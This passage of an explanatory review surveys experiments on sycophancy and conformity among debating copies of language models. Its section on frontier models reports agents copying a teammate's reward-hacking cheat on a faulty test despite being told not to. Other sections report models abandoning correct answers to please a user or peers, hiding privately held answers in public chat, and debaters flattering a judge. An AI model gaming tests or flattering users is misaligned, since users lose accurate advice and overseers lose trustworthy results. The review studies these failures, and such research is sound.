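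The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when the prompt called them AI assistants, and 11.8% when it called them humans. The rate for the human label was not reliably different from the rate for no label. The models therefore conformed more to a majority labelled as AI assistants than to one labelled as humans, but only by 5.6 points. When the models reasoned before answering, conformity to unlabelled participants halved to 6.7%, and the gap between the AI and human labels shrank to less than one point.

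Arbitrary group labels had a larger effect. The prompt told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", and the wrong majority belonged either to the same group or to "Group Green". The model followed the wrong majority 16.4% of the time when they shared a group and 4.2% of the time when they didn't. Labeling other agents as members of the model's group may therefore matter more than whether they are AI systems. Debate prompts that refer to "other agents" could have some of this effect, and calling the copies a team might strengthen it.

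The humans in this experiment were fellow participants, not the user waiting for the answer. Wang and colleagues tested something closer to the boiler case by attributing an opinion either to the user ("I believe") or to somebody else ("they believe"). All seven models agreed more with an opinion when it was attributed to the user, by 13.6% on average. Claims of expertise made almost no difference to these small models, although *Why LLMs Give In* found that models gave in more to a user who claimed to be a physician.

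A human's expertise can also matter when that human is not the user. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models deferred more to human experts than to other language models, and that the supposed source of a belief could outweigh the information it carried. So a copy that passes on the woman's preference as "the customer would like a new one" might have less influence than one that writes "a heating engineer recommends a new one".

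These comparisons suggest that peers have no large advantage simply because they are AI systems. One user's opinion seems to influence a model more than one third party's. The peers in Kumarappan and Mujoo's study had more influence because there were several of them, they argued well, and the prompt stated their shared answer plainly. Soffer and colleagues tested the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with seven unlabelled participants, more than twice as many, but it followed them at most 17% of the time, probably in part because they gave only the letter of their answer.

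### How many copies she needs at the start

Kumarappan and Mujoo also varied how many of four peers argued for the wrong answer while the rest argued for the right one. In a debate among five copies, each copy reads four others, so their results show roughly how a copy that had resisted the user would respond to the other copies.

| Peers giving the wrong answer | Quoted in the user's message | Placed as the model's own output |
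|---|---|---|
| Two of four | under 13% | 6.5% |
| Three of four | 12.8% | 60.3% |
| Four of four | 80.3% | 97.5% |

Llama gave way frequently only when at least three of its four peers were wrong. But if three or four copies recommend "replace" before the discussion starts, the woman already has a majority. Turning 4–1 into 5–0 would not change the recommendation, but it would hide the one objection that a plain vote would have shown her.

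Discussion can change the group's answer only if a minority wins over part of the majority. If two of five copies side with the user, one of the other three must switch while the two keep their answer. Each of the three would read two recommendations for each side, and Llama rarely switched in that position. Each of the two would read three recommendations against its own. On these numbers, peer influence among copies of Llama would mostly enlarge majorities that the user's remark had already created.

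The copies would also split less often than the 44% suggests, because a model gives way far more readily on some questions than on others. On questions where a copy almost always or almost never gives way, all five would start on the same side and have no disagreement to debate. The two-step argument applies to the questions in between.

### One dissenting voice

Llama gave up its answer far less often when Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced one of three wrong peers with one that argued for the right answer. The rate fell from 75.8% to 5.3% when the peers were quoted in the user's message, from 97.8% to 24.5% when their text appeared as Llama's own output, and from 97.8% to 44.3% when it appeared as tool output. With a split panel, there could be no sentence saying the peers were unanimous, which may account for some of the difference.

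A dissenter that said only "I disagree with the other models. The answer is D" had 80 to 90% of the full effect. Poor arguments for the right answer had less effect than this bare statement when the text appeared as Llama's own output or as a tool's. Naming the right option seems to have been enough when the model already preferred it.

Soffer and colleagues found that a single ally did not reduce average conformity. When one of their seven unlabelled participants gave the right answer, average conformity was 14.1%, compared with 13.3% without this ally. Five of the 12 models conformed more with an ally. The four largest conformed less, but by no more than 3.5 points. Small and medium-sized models mostly kept the wrong answer until the participants who were right approached a majority.

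The difference more likely arose because the bare letters of Soffer and colleagues had not moved most models much, leaving an ally little conformity to remove, than simply because their dissenter was more heavily outnumbered. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried one dissenter among six peers, and Llama's rate still fell from 78% to 20%. Labels made the ally's effect less predictable. When a lone human gave the right answer against an AI majority, conformity was 20.0%, slightly above the 17.4% without an ally.

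In both experiments the model could already answer the question, and the dissenter only had to support that answer. The model may have no such answer to the boiler question. It could also be more easily swayed by its peers on matters of opinion. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted standard averaging equations to discussions among agents of the same type and found average susceptibilities above 80%, meaning that the discussion counted for far more than the agents' initial opinions. The newer models that Yang measured generally moved much less towards their neighbours.

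### Where the pressure acts inside a model

Researchers have examined models' internal activity to find out whether users and peers change a model's answer in the same way. If they do, a copy that has resisted one might also resist the other. Otherwise, the two effects might add up in a debate.

A language model processes a prompt in a sequence of layers, each of which updates an internal state. To find the layers where a message takes effect, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on the plain question and save its internal state at every layer. They then run it again with the peers' messages in the prompt, replacing the state at one layer with the saved one. If this restores the right answer, the messages had already taken effect by that layer.

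In Llama, overwriting the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because later layers still had access to the messages and could change the answer again. Overwriting began to restore the right answer at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards it recovered about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. So the peers' messages took effect between layers 14 and 18. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same range in Mistral-7B.

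Wang and colleagues reported a later shift when the same Llama model read a single user's opinion. They worked out which answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer, and found that its preference turned towards the user's answer at about layer 19. The model's internal state differed most from its state without the opinion only in later layers. They also used patching to swap states between the two runs. Putting the state from the plain question into the run with the user's opinion reduced agreement with the user, and the reverse swap produced agreement. But for Llama they patched the last layer, where little computation remains, so the result cannot show where the opinion first took effect.

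Users and peers may influence a model by the same route at different strengths, as Zhang and Chen suppose. On calculation questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the effect of an insistent user to the same layers as the effect of peers, with the largest recovery from patching at layer 18. Nobody in these studies patched a model while it was reading a user's opinion and peers' answers together, as a debating copy does.

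Inside Llama, the peers' messages mainly weakened activity that normally accompanies reasoning about such questions. When Kumarappan and Mujoo reset 100 of the most affected features to their normal values, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 22 points, but that of the right answer rose by only 3.5. *Silent Dissent* (2026) concludes that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise. If so, a copy that has yielded could recover its first answer once a peer states it, which would fit the strong effect of a dissenter on Llama.

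### Whether training on human approval is to blame

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested whether such training also explains yielding to peers by comparing four tuned models with their base versions, which had learned only to predict text. The base versions yielded at least as often as the tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Tuning cut the rate at which Gemma yielded to named peers from about 57% to 15%, but raised Mistral's from 58% to 87%.

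In a related theoretical argument, Soffer and colleagues say that human feedback rewards a model for pleasing the person it answers, not a fellow participant. A tendency to please also wouldn't explain why a model would follow "Group Green" less than an unlabelled majority. They think models learned from human writing to trust insiders.

These results do not show that agreement with a user and agreement with other agents have different causes, because Kumarappan and Mujoo did not test the base models with the insistent user. Wang and colleagues' seven models included OPT and Pythia, which had no training on human feedback, and both often repeated the user's answer. But they are weak models and may have had no answer of their own to give up. Training that makes a model less likely to agree with users may therefore leave copies just as likely to agree with one another.

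### Right answers that agents abandon in debate

Unlike scripted peers, debating agents can change their answers. Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's vote before the debate with its vote after two rounds. The prompts included no user opinion. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debating, by 0.8 to 8 points, though many of these losses are individually within the margin of error. Three of the groups consisted of copies of a single model. Results on MMLU and school mathematics were mixed.

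In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like peer pressure, but a right answer that no other agent shares may also be a lucky guess, and the study did not test how often agents change their answers when they are simply asked again.

They directly tested whether the agents knew better and agreed just to be pleasant, by telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents kept no more of their right answers, and in many cases abandoned more of them. This is some evidence against that explanation, although a sentence about payoffs may not give a language model much incentive.

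*Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, by Yao, Shang and colleagues, defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's role in the debate. A sycophantic debater gives up a right answer to match the others, and a sycophantic judge, whose job is to pick the best answer, endorses a polished response without checking it. The experiments used groups of two or three agents built from Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B or both, and again included no user opinion.

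Yao and colleagues studied debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right, and counted how many ended with at least one agent wrong. On common-sense questions, 82% of such debates between two copies of Qwen ended this way, compared with 43% among three copies. The rate may be lower among three because a right agent can have an ally, which is impossible in a pair that disagrees, or because groups of three that disagree often start with a right majority.

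They also had GPT-5-mini rate from 0 to 100 how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Debaters with higher scores gave up right answers more often (a correlation of 0.90), and judges with higher scores picked wrong answers more often (0.64). The correlation for debaters is partly circular, because an agent that drops its own answer for a peer's will usually get a high score.

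In a better test, researchers told agents to be more or less agreeable, on an eight-level scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Groups did worst when the debaters were highly agreeable. Yet across 45 combinations of levels, two copies of Qwen got between 82.0% and 83.9% of common-sense questions right, and changing the judge's level made little difference. Either agreeableness explains only a small part of the errors, or such instructions barely change how agreeable the agents are.

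The two-step argument also assumes that peers can correct a copy's wrong answer as easily as they can lead it to one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites evidence against this assumption. Agreement among wrong peers increased harmful changes more than agreement among right peers increased helpful ones. If the same is true with a user present, copies that side with a mistaken user would persuade the others more easily than the others could correct them. This would fit the growing agreement with a wrong user in Kasprova and colleagues' mixed-model group.

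### Peer influence in frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and several are more than two years old. Vaid (2026) tested recent models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, though on cheating rather than opinions. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and were told not to write code just to pass it. Before submitting, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

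When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. Peer influence can be strong in recent models, even against an explicit instruction, but it varies between models as much as deference to users does.

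A cheat is more useful to an agent than an opinion because it shows how to pass a test that honest code fails. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Agents also cheated more when told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. With no teammate's work to look at, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading this, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't read it. So part of what looks like influence from teammates is information about what the system will accept. A user's stated preference may give debating copies similar information.

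Approval also made dissent less effective. After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat was unmarked in the record, but 82% did when it was marked as accepted. The dissenters who protected Llama argued only against other models, whereas a copy that recommends repairing the boiler would also be arguing against the user's stated preference. It could therefore have much less effect than Kumarappan and Mujoo's results suggest.

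Vaid's results also differ from the Llama results on how agents treat their own earlier work. All 84 agents copied a cheat that the record attributed to a teammate, but only 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own previous attempt. In Llama, text in the position of the model's own output had more influence. The two tests differ in many ways, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a current model will stick to its first answer in a debate.

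Vaid's networks also suggest that a minority can sometimes win over a majority. Each network contained 256 copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and each copy saw the code of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. But agents could also see that the honest code had failed the test, and in a separate experiment, seeing that failure alone led 14% of agents to cheat. A copy that recommends repairing the boiler doesn't fail in front of the others, so the others would have less reason to abandon its answer.

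## Experiments with groups of identical models

When no user states an opinion, discussion among copies of one model might push them to a more extreme position, bring them together in the middle, return them to the answer the model favours anyway, or leave them where they started. Experiments on this belong to the "user silent" side of the four-cell comparison, but their results also matter when a user states an opinion, because any drift that discussion causes by itself will add to the user's influence or work against it.

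### A direct test of group polarization

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on Moscovici and Zavalloni's study of French students. They gave four agents starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, had them discuss a question until they agreed, and then asked each agent for its own rating. In each run, all four agents were copies of the same model, either DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash or Gemma 4 26B. The group's average started at +1.5, so polarization would have raised it.

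Over 24 runs, the average fell by 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between runs. The margin of error is about 0.24 either way, so the copies may not have moved at all. The students' attitude to de Gaulle rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and a rise that large falls outside the margin. In 21 of the runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, which looks like compromise.

The design left little room for polarization, though. The copy at +3 was already at the top of the scale and could only stay there or move down. Liu and colleagues had assigned the ratings, so no copy had reached its position through its own arguments. The discussions were also short, averaging 2.5 speaking turns among four agents. The result depended on the wording of the agents' profiles, and with one version the average fell by 0.44. In earlier trial runs with the same starting ratings, the groups agreed on a position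 0.58 points closer to the centre than their starting average.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the runs with one sentence added to every agent's profile.

| What the added sentence said | Effect on the group's shift | Speaking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | – | 2.5 |
| The agent would rather not hold the group up | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| The agent agrees more easily with arguments it hasn't heard before | +0.19 | 2.3 |
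| The agent would rather say what it thinks than end up in the middle | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| This is a question of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| The agent cares about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |

The first added sentence represents conformity, and the second, about new arguments, represents persuasive-arguments theory. Liu and colleagues count an effect as established if its 90% interval excludes zero. Only the conformity sentence met this standard, with an interval from about −0.43 to −0.03. The interval for the sentence about new arguments, about −0.02 to +0.40, only just includes zero. With five sentences tested, there was also roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would meet this standard by chance. These results are therefore weak evidence for preferring either explanation.

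The sentence about new arguments makes the copies more receptive to them but doesn't supply any, and copies that all start with the same arguments can't offer each other new ones. This could also explain why the agents that preferred to say what they thought talked two and a half times as much without becoming reliably more extreme.

In an older experiment, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues had copies of a model play Republicans and Democrats in political debates. Some of the debates included copies that agreed from the start. According to *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), when two Republican agents debated each other, or two Democrats debated with a neutral agent, the partisan agents' attitudes stayed the same or moved towards the centre.

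*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites simulations of whole social networks that ended in consensus, echo chambers or polarization. In this research, "polarization" often means that a population splits into opposing camps, not that a like-minded group moves further in one direction. In one of these simulations, echo chambers formed mainly when the network's matching algorithm encouraged them. A standard debate has no comparable mechanism, because every copy reads all the others. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), opinions moved towards neutral with every model, network structure and recommender system tested.

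Another reason simulations with mixed models are a poor guide to copies is that built-in differences between models can affect who influences whom. When *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* put five different models in one discussion, influence became very uneven. Agents with extreme views responded only to some of the others, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large mediated between them. Copies of one model lack these built-in differences, though their prompts can create some.

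### Drift towards the model's own view

Taubenfeld and colleagues' main finding was that agents drift towards their model's own political leaning. They added a copy with no party and treated its position as the model's own. This copy kept its position while the partisans moved towards it. When it leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side shifted substantially towards it, and when it had no lean, the two partisans converged in the middle. The partisans also drifted this way without the neutral copy, so its arguments cannot fully explain the drift.

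Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured this drift in pairs of copies. They used twelve topics, including vaccines, abortion, and whether pizza is better than sushi. They assigned each copy an opinion between −2 and +2 and had the pair exchange arguments for five rounds. After each round, they asked both copies for their opinions in a separate query that was kept out of the conversation.

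On most topics, the pairs moved towards the same opinion regardless of where they started, mostly in the first round. That opinion was often close to the one the model gives when it isn't assigned one. It was near the scientific consensus on scientific questions and closer to neutral on matters of taste.

Brockers and colleagues describe a copy's change of opinion as the sum of several pulls. Leaving out the smaller ones, and the fact that they all fade over the rounds, the equation is

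change = α × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + β × (model's view − own opinion).

Here α is the strength of the partner's influence and β is the strength of the pull towards the model's own view. The table shows the result of one exchange with invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.4.

| Starting opinions | Model's own view | After one exchange | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +2 | +1.4 and +1.4 | Group polarization |
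| +1 and +1 | 0 | +0.6 and +0.6 | Moderation |
| +2 and −2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Compromise |
| +2 and −2 | +1 | +0.4 and +0.4 | One side persuading the other |

In the first row, the copies become more extreme even though neither has influenced the other. A researcher who sees this pattern therefore has to check the model's unprompted opinion before attributing the change to the discussion.

In the four smaller open models that Brockers and colleagues tested, the model's own view was generally the strongest influence. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner's influence tended to be stronger than that of the model's own view. But copies of those two models also changed their opinions least, so this may only mean that the model's own view had a weak influence. The opinions of the two Grok copies hardly moved closer together.

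These estimates depend on the equation being roughly right. Training provides a more direct test. Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of the model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each with a different level of agreement that the issue is important. The point towards which the copies drifted moved in line with the training, and was negative only in the version trained on strong disagreement. This is good evidence that the point is largely determined by the model's weights.

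Some models also tended to agree with whatever statement the researchers put to them. DolphinMixtral, for example, leaned towards agreeing both that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky and that he is not. Llama-3.1-8B had a strong tendency to agree, Qwen2.5-7B tended to disagree, and GPT-4o-mini and Grok had almost no tendency either way. A tendency to agree with any statement could therefore explain part of the agreement in Kasprova and colleagues' group, which included two small Llama models.

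A pull towards the model's own view would tend to weaken a user's influence as discussion goes on. Suppose the model's own view is 0, and the woman's remark about her boiler moves two copies from 0 to +1. With the invented values above, one exchange brings them down to +0.6. A single copy asked again would fall just as far, so amplification is zero. If her remark stays in the prompt, it might also change the model's "own view", since that is just what the model answers to a given prompt. Discussion would then move the copies towards an answer she had already influenced.

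The pull seems weaker in newer models, at least on questions of opinion. In Yang's groups of frontier models, the average opinion stayed close to where it started.

### Disagreement in words and changes of position

Copies of a recent model may also barely change their positions. Qian used 50 survey questions on political and social issues to compare three kinds of groups: three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different models from one developer, and models from three developers. The members first answered alone, then replied to one another in pairs or threes. With each reply, they also reported how much they agreed with the message they were answering and which option they now chose. The other members saw only the replies, not these reports.

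Qian also varied the tone of each turn. In friendly turns, Qian told the member to look for common ground. In hostile turns, Qian told it to test the other's position and avoid agreeing without a good reason. Neutral turns had no such instruction. The table shows how members of two-member debates described their replies.

| Group | Tone | Strongly agree | Leaning agree | Leaning disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
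| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | Friendly | 92.3% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | Neutral | 87.3% | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | Hostile | 16.7% | 71.3% | 12.0% |
| Three developers' models | Neutral | 66.7% | 12.0% | 21.0% |
| Three developers' models | Hostile | 9.7% | 46.0% | 43.7% |

The hostile instruction made the copies qualify their agreement, but they leaned towards disagreement no more often than with no instruction. In the mixed groups, the same instruction doubled the rate of disagreement, to 43.7%. Yet the copies changed their answers almost as often as members of mixed groups did, in 4.1% of turns compared with 4.8%. By the end of a debate, about 95% of the copies still held their original answer.

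A model can agree or disagree with a message without changing its position, because a message contains reasons as well as a conclusion. In one of Qian's mixed-group debates, both members rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under a hostile instruction, one attacked two of the other's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right. The other accepted the corrections and rewrote its argument, but both kept their original answer. A researcher who counted the objections would find a lively debate, but the person who asked the question would have received the same answer without it.

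To check that members described their replies honestly, Qian had a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate the replies without seeing the members' labels. For pairs of copies, its ratings matched the labels 91% of the time. So the hostile instruction changed the copies' replies, though it rarely changed their choices.

Copies rarely switched partly because they seldom disagreed. In the 667 turns that Qian sampled, a copy faced a peer who leaned toward a different conclusion only 77 times, and it changed its own conclusion in about 17 of those cases (22%). Members of the mixed groups did so in about 19 of 176 cases (11%). These counts are small and the cases are not independent, but they suggest that copies disagree less often than members of mixed groups and are more likely to change their conclusions when they do. If a user's remark split the copies, they might therefore change their answers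 at a higher rate than 4.1%.

Copies usually conceded openly when they switched answers. In 16 cases a copy strongly agreed with a peer's objection to its answer, and it switched every time. Copies that kept disagreeing switched about 2% of the time. Qian describes one copy that conceded because its peer pointed out that it had overlooked how people ordinarily read the survey question. That fits persuasive-arguments theory, but Qian thinks such new considerations are rare when every copy has the same prompt and knowledge.

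Qian tested forced disagreement in pairs of different models, but not in copies of one model. One member was secretly instructed to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other changed its option 7.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the 6.4% in the ordinary debates. In some cases, it endorsed its own reasoning less strongly. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its earlier statement fell from 6.76 to 5.54 on a scale of 1 to 7.

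Stating an answer seems to commit a model to it. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 46% when the prompt contained only the question, and 93% when the conversation also included its own answer. For Inkling, another open model, the figures were 78% and 99%. If the woman's remark determines a copy's first answer, later discussion may mostly preserve that answer, as happened with Tetlock's participants who had already committed themselves. Discussion would then neither increase nor reduce her influence much.

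### Debate against self-correction

When a question has a right answer, researchers can also check whether copies move towards it. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna ran teams of ten copies for three rounds. After the first round, each copy read the answers, brief reasons and stated confidence of the other nine, then answered again. The most common final answer became the team's answer.

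Two control conditions had the same number of rounds as the debate and also ended in a vote. In self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In the other control, each copy also read reasoning about unrelated problems, which shows the effect of adding irrelevant text. The arithmetic problems were school exercises with unusually large numbers, and the exam questions covered subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

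| Test | Model | Single answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

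Compared with a single answer, Qwen gained 33 points on arithmetic when its copies debated and 35 points when they voted without seeing one another's answers, so the gain came from answering several times and voting. Debate did no better than self-correction in any of the six comparisons. It also used between two and three and a half times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because every copy read the answers of nine others. Qwen's arithmetic result comes from 1,017 problems, but the other rows come from 100 questions each, so differences of a few points in those rows could be chance.

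Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three kinds of failure: copies conform to the majority, the extra text disrupts correct reasoning, and the vote discards right answers that some copies had found.

The paper's evidence for conformity is weaker than its reported "modal sycophancy" rate of up to 85.5% implies. The paper describes this rate as copies abandoning their own reasoning for the most common peer answer, but the rate includes every copy that ends on that answer, even those that held it from the start. In a later test with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, the rate reached 97.4% in a round in which only 2.2% of copies changed their answers.

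Comparing debate with self-correction gives a fairer estimate of how much reading one another raises agreement among copies. On arithmetic, 83.5% of Qwen copies gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. Across both tests, reading one another raised agreement by 8 to 11 percentage points among Qwen copies and 16 to 21 points among Llama copies. When each Qwen copy read only two others, agreement on exam questions was no higher than after self-correction, although the modal sycophancy rate was still 77%.

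Ministral showed the second kind of failure on arithmetic. Its copies gave up a right answer 70% of the time during debate, and they agreed less afterward than they did after self-correction. Compared with self-correction, reading unrelated reasoning lowered their accuracy by 17 points and debate lowered it by 28, so more than half of the drop from debate may have come from having more text to read.

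At least one Ministral copy ended with the right answer on 53.0% of the arithmetic problems, but the team's vote was right on only 20.7%. Such a gap can also arise without debate. With ten copies and four options, some copy will often be right by luck, and on the exam questions the gap was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models.

At least one copy had the right answer less often after debate than after self-correction. For Llama on the exam questions, the rates were 69.3% after debate and 89.3% after self-correction. For Qwen, they were 74.3% and 87.7%. So discussion among copies removes minority answers, sometimes including correct ones.

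Smaller tests on stronger models, with only 100 questions each, gave mixed results. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B reached 96.5% agreement on arithmetic after debate and 79.3% after self-correction, but they were right slightly less often after debate. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, scored 90% on the exam questions with debate and 87% with self-correction. On arithmetic, self-correction was ahead by less than two points.

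### One copy that never gives way

All the copies in these experiments were free to change their answers, but a user who has made up her mind won't change hers. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, tested a similar case by including stubborn agents in some groups of copies. Ten copies of one model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and none, one or three of them were instructed to keep arguing for a particular false answer. The ordinary copies received no warning. After each round, the researchers privately asked each ordinary copy for its answer.

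Without a stubborn agent, 0.6% of ordinary copies ended on the false answer. That rate rose to 44.8% with one stubborn agent and 60.5% with three. These figures are averages over six models and three sets of questions. With one stubborn agent, the rate ranged from 19% to 74%.

Huang and colleagues also paired one stubborn agent with one ordinary copy. This is close to the comparison needed to measure amplification, with the stubborn agent in the user's place. On the same questions, 45.6% of the lone copies ended on the false answer, compared with 39.3% of the nine ordinary copies in a group. Both rates would be near zero without the stubborn agent, so amplification is about −6 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant. The eight extra copies gave little protection against the false answer, but they did not make it more common.

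The stubborn agent spoke once per round in both conditions, so it wrote half of the messages in the pair and a tenth in the group. The other copies may have diluted its messages but also passed on the false answer, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

There is some evidence that the ordinary copies passed the false answer on to one another. With three stubborn agents, a copy that did not yet hold the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no other ordinary copy had done so, and a 66% chance if at least five had. This doesn't prove that the copies influenced one another, because some questions are easier to mislead a model about, and on those questions more copies will already have switched and more will be about to.

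With three stubborn agents, ordinary copies gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one discussion about a Dutch painter's birthplace, a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had adopted the false answer in private, but in the chat it only asked why people's answers differed. Copies that still held the right answer rejected the false one in the chat in only about 62% of their turns.

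This reverses Qian's pattern, in which the copies changed their wording but not their answers. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi (2026) placed a persistently biased minority among neutral agents and found a pattern closer to Qian's. The agents' language became very similar even where their numerical opinions moved only moderately. Anyone studying a user's influence therefore needs to measure both language and opinions, since a transcript can exaggerate a change of position or hide one.

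A private answer might only summarise the chat, so Huang and colleagues asked the same copies for their own view, and 86% of the false answers stayed false. The last five rounds of discussion were still in the copies' context, so "belief" here means only the answer a model gives with that discussion present.

A model's accuracy before the discussion was a poor predictor of how well it held to its correct answers. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B both answered 85% correctly before the discussion. When faced with three agents that would not change their answers, copies of HY3 abandoned 25% of their correct answers, and copies of GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 80%. All copies of a model share its tendency to give in, so adding more copies cannot make up for it.

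### How much the stubborn agent resembles a user

The stubborn agent resembles an insistent user because every copy reads its messages and nothing the copies write can change its answer. In the voter model, such an agent is called a zealot. In five of the six models, half of the eventual damage from the false answer had occurred after one round and about 80% by the fourth, so a debate of ordinary length would give a persistent user enough time to do most of the damage.

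But the agent was one of ten participants, and some models, such as Gemma in Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, follow a user more readily than they follow other agents. An actual user might therefore have moved some of these models further. However, the agent argued for its answer 16 times, whereas the woman with the boiler mentions her preference once and gives no reasons.

The timing also differs. The discussions opened with a neutral introduction, and the ordinary copies met the false answer only when the stubborn agent spoke. In most debates for a user, the user's opinion is in the prompt from the start, so it can shape the first answers that the copies then keep. Huang and colleagues saw signs that copies stick to what they have said publicly. Among copies that held the right answer before a round and spoke first in it, 1.8% of those that corrected the false answer had adopted it by the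 end of the round, compared with 27.8% of those that endorsed it. The copies that endorsed it may already have been wavering, so their statements may not have caused the difference.

The questions in this experiment also had known answers, which gave the ordinary copies something to defend, as the boiler question might not.

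## Experiments in which a human judges or reads the debate

A group's agreement with its user matters mostly because it can affect what she believes or does. If the woman with the boiler reads the copies' arguments herself, one good objection might change her mind, or five matching recommendations might lead her to decide too soon. Some researchers have shown people two opposed debaters, and others have shown them several agents that agree. None of these experiments had copies of one model debate freely in front of a real person whose opinion they knew, so each result covers only part of the woman's situation.

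### Two copies on opposite sides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, designed debate with a human judge as a way to train AI systems. A model plays the game against itself:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true things.
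4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

*AI safety via debate* gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the first exchange would have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the first test, an image classifier took the judge's place and saw only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

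The copies have no reason to yield to each other, because a copy that concedes loses. But both gain by pleasing the judge, and the rules allow them to give the same answer. Suppose the woman judging the debate would side with a copy arguing for repair only 35% of the time, however good its arguments. If its opponent says "replace", a copy then wins 50% of the time by also saying "replace" and 35% of the time by saying "repair", so both copies recommend replacement. If good arguments for repair could persuade her 60% of the time, both copies would do better to recommend repair. Copies that choose their own side will therefore repeat her opinion whenever they expect that they can't change it.

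Assigning the copies opposite sides guarantees that she hears the case for repair, but either copy can still adapt its argument to what it knows about her. The copy arguing for replacement can tell her that she was right all along. The copy arguing for repair can exaggerate how long a repair would last because it knows she fears a breakdown in January.

Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the user needs only the agent's opening answer. A model that had learned to win debates by flattering judges could then flatter the user with no opponent to object.

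### Debaters that know the judge's opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models choose their side to suit the judge. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their opinions on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently when they were reworded. For each question, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, such as a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice for a model that put duty above retribution. The model then chose which side to defend, either against another model or as the judge's only adviser.

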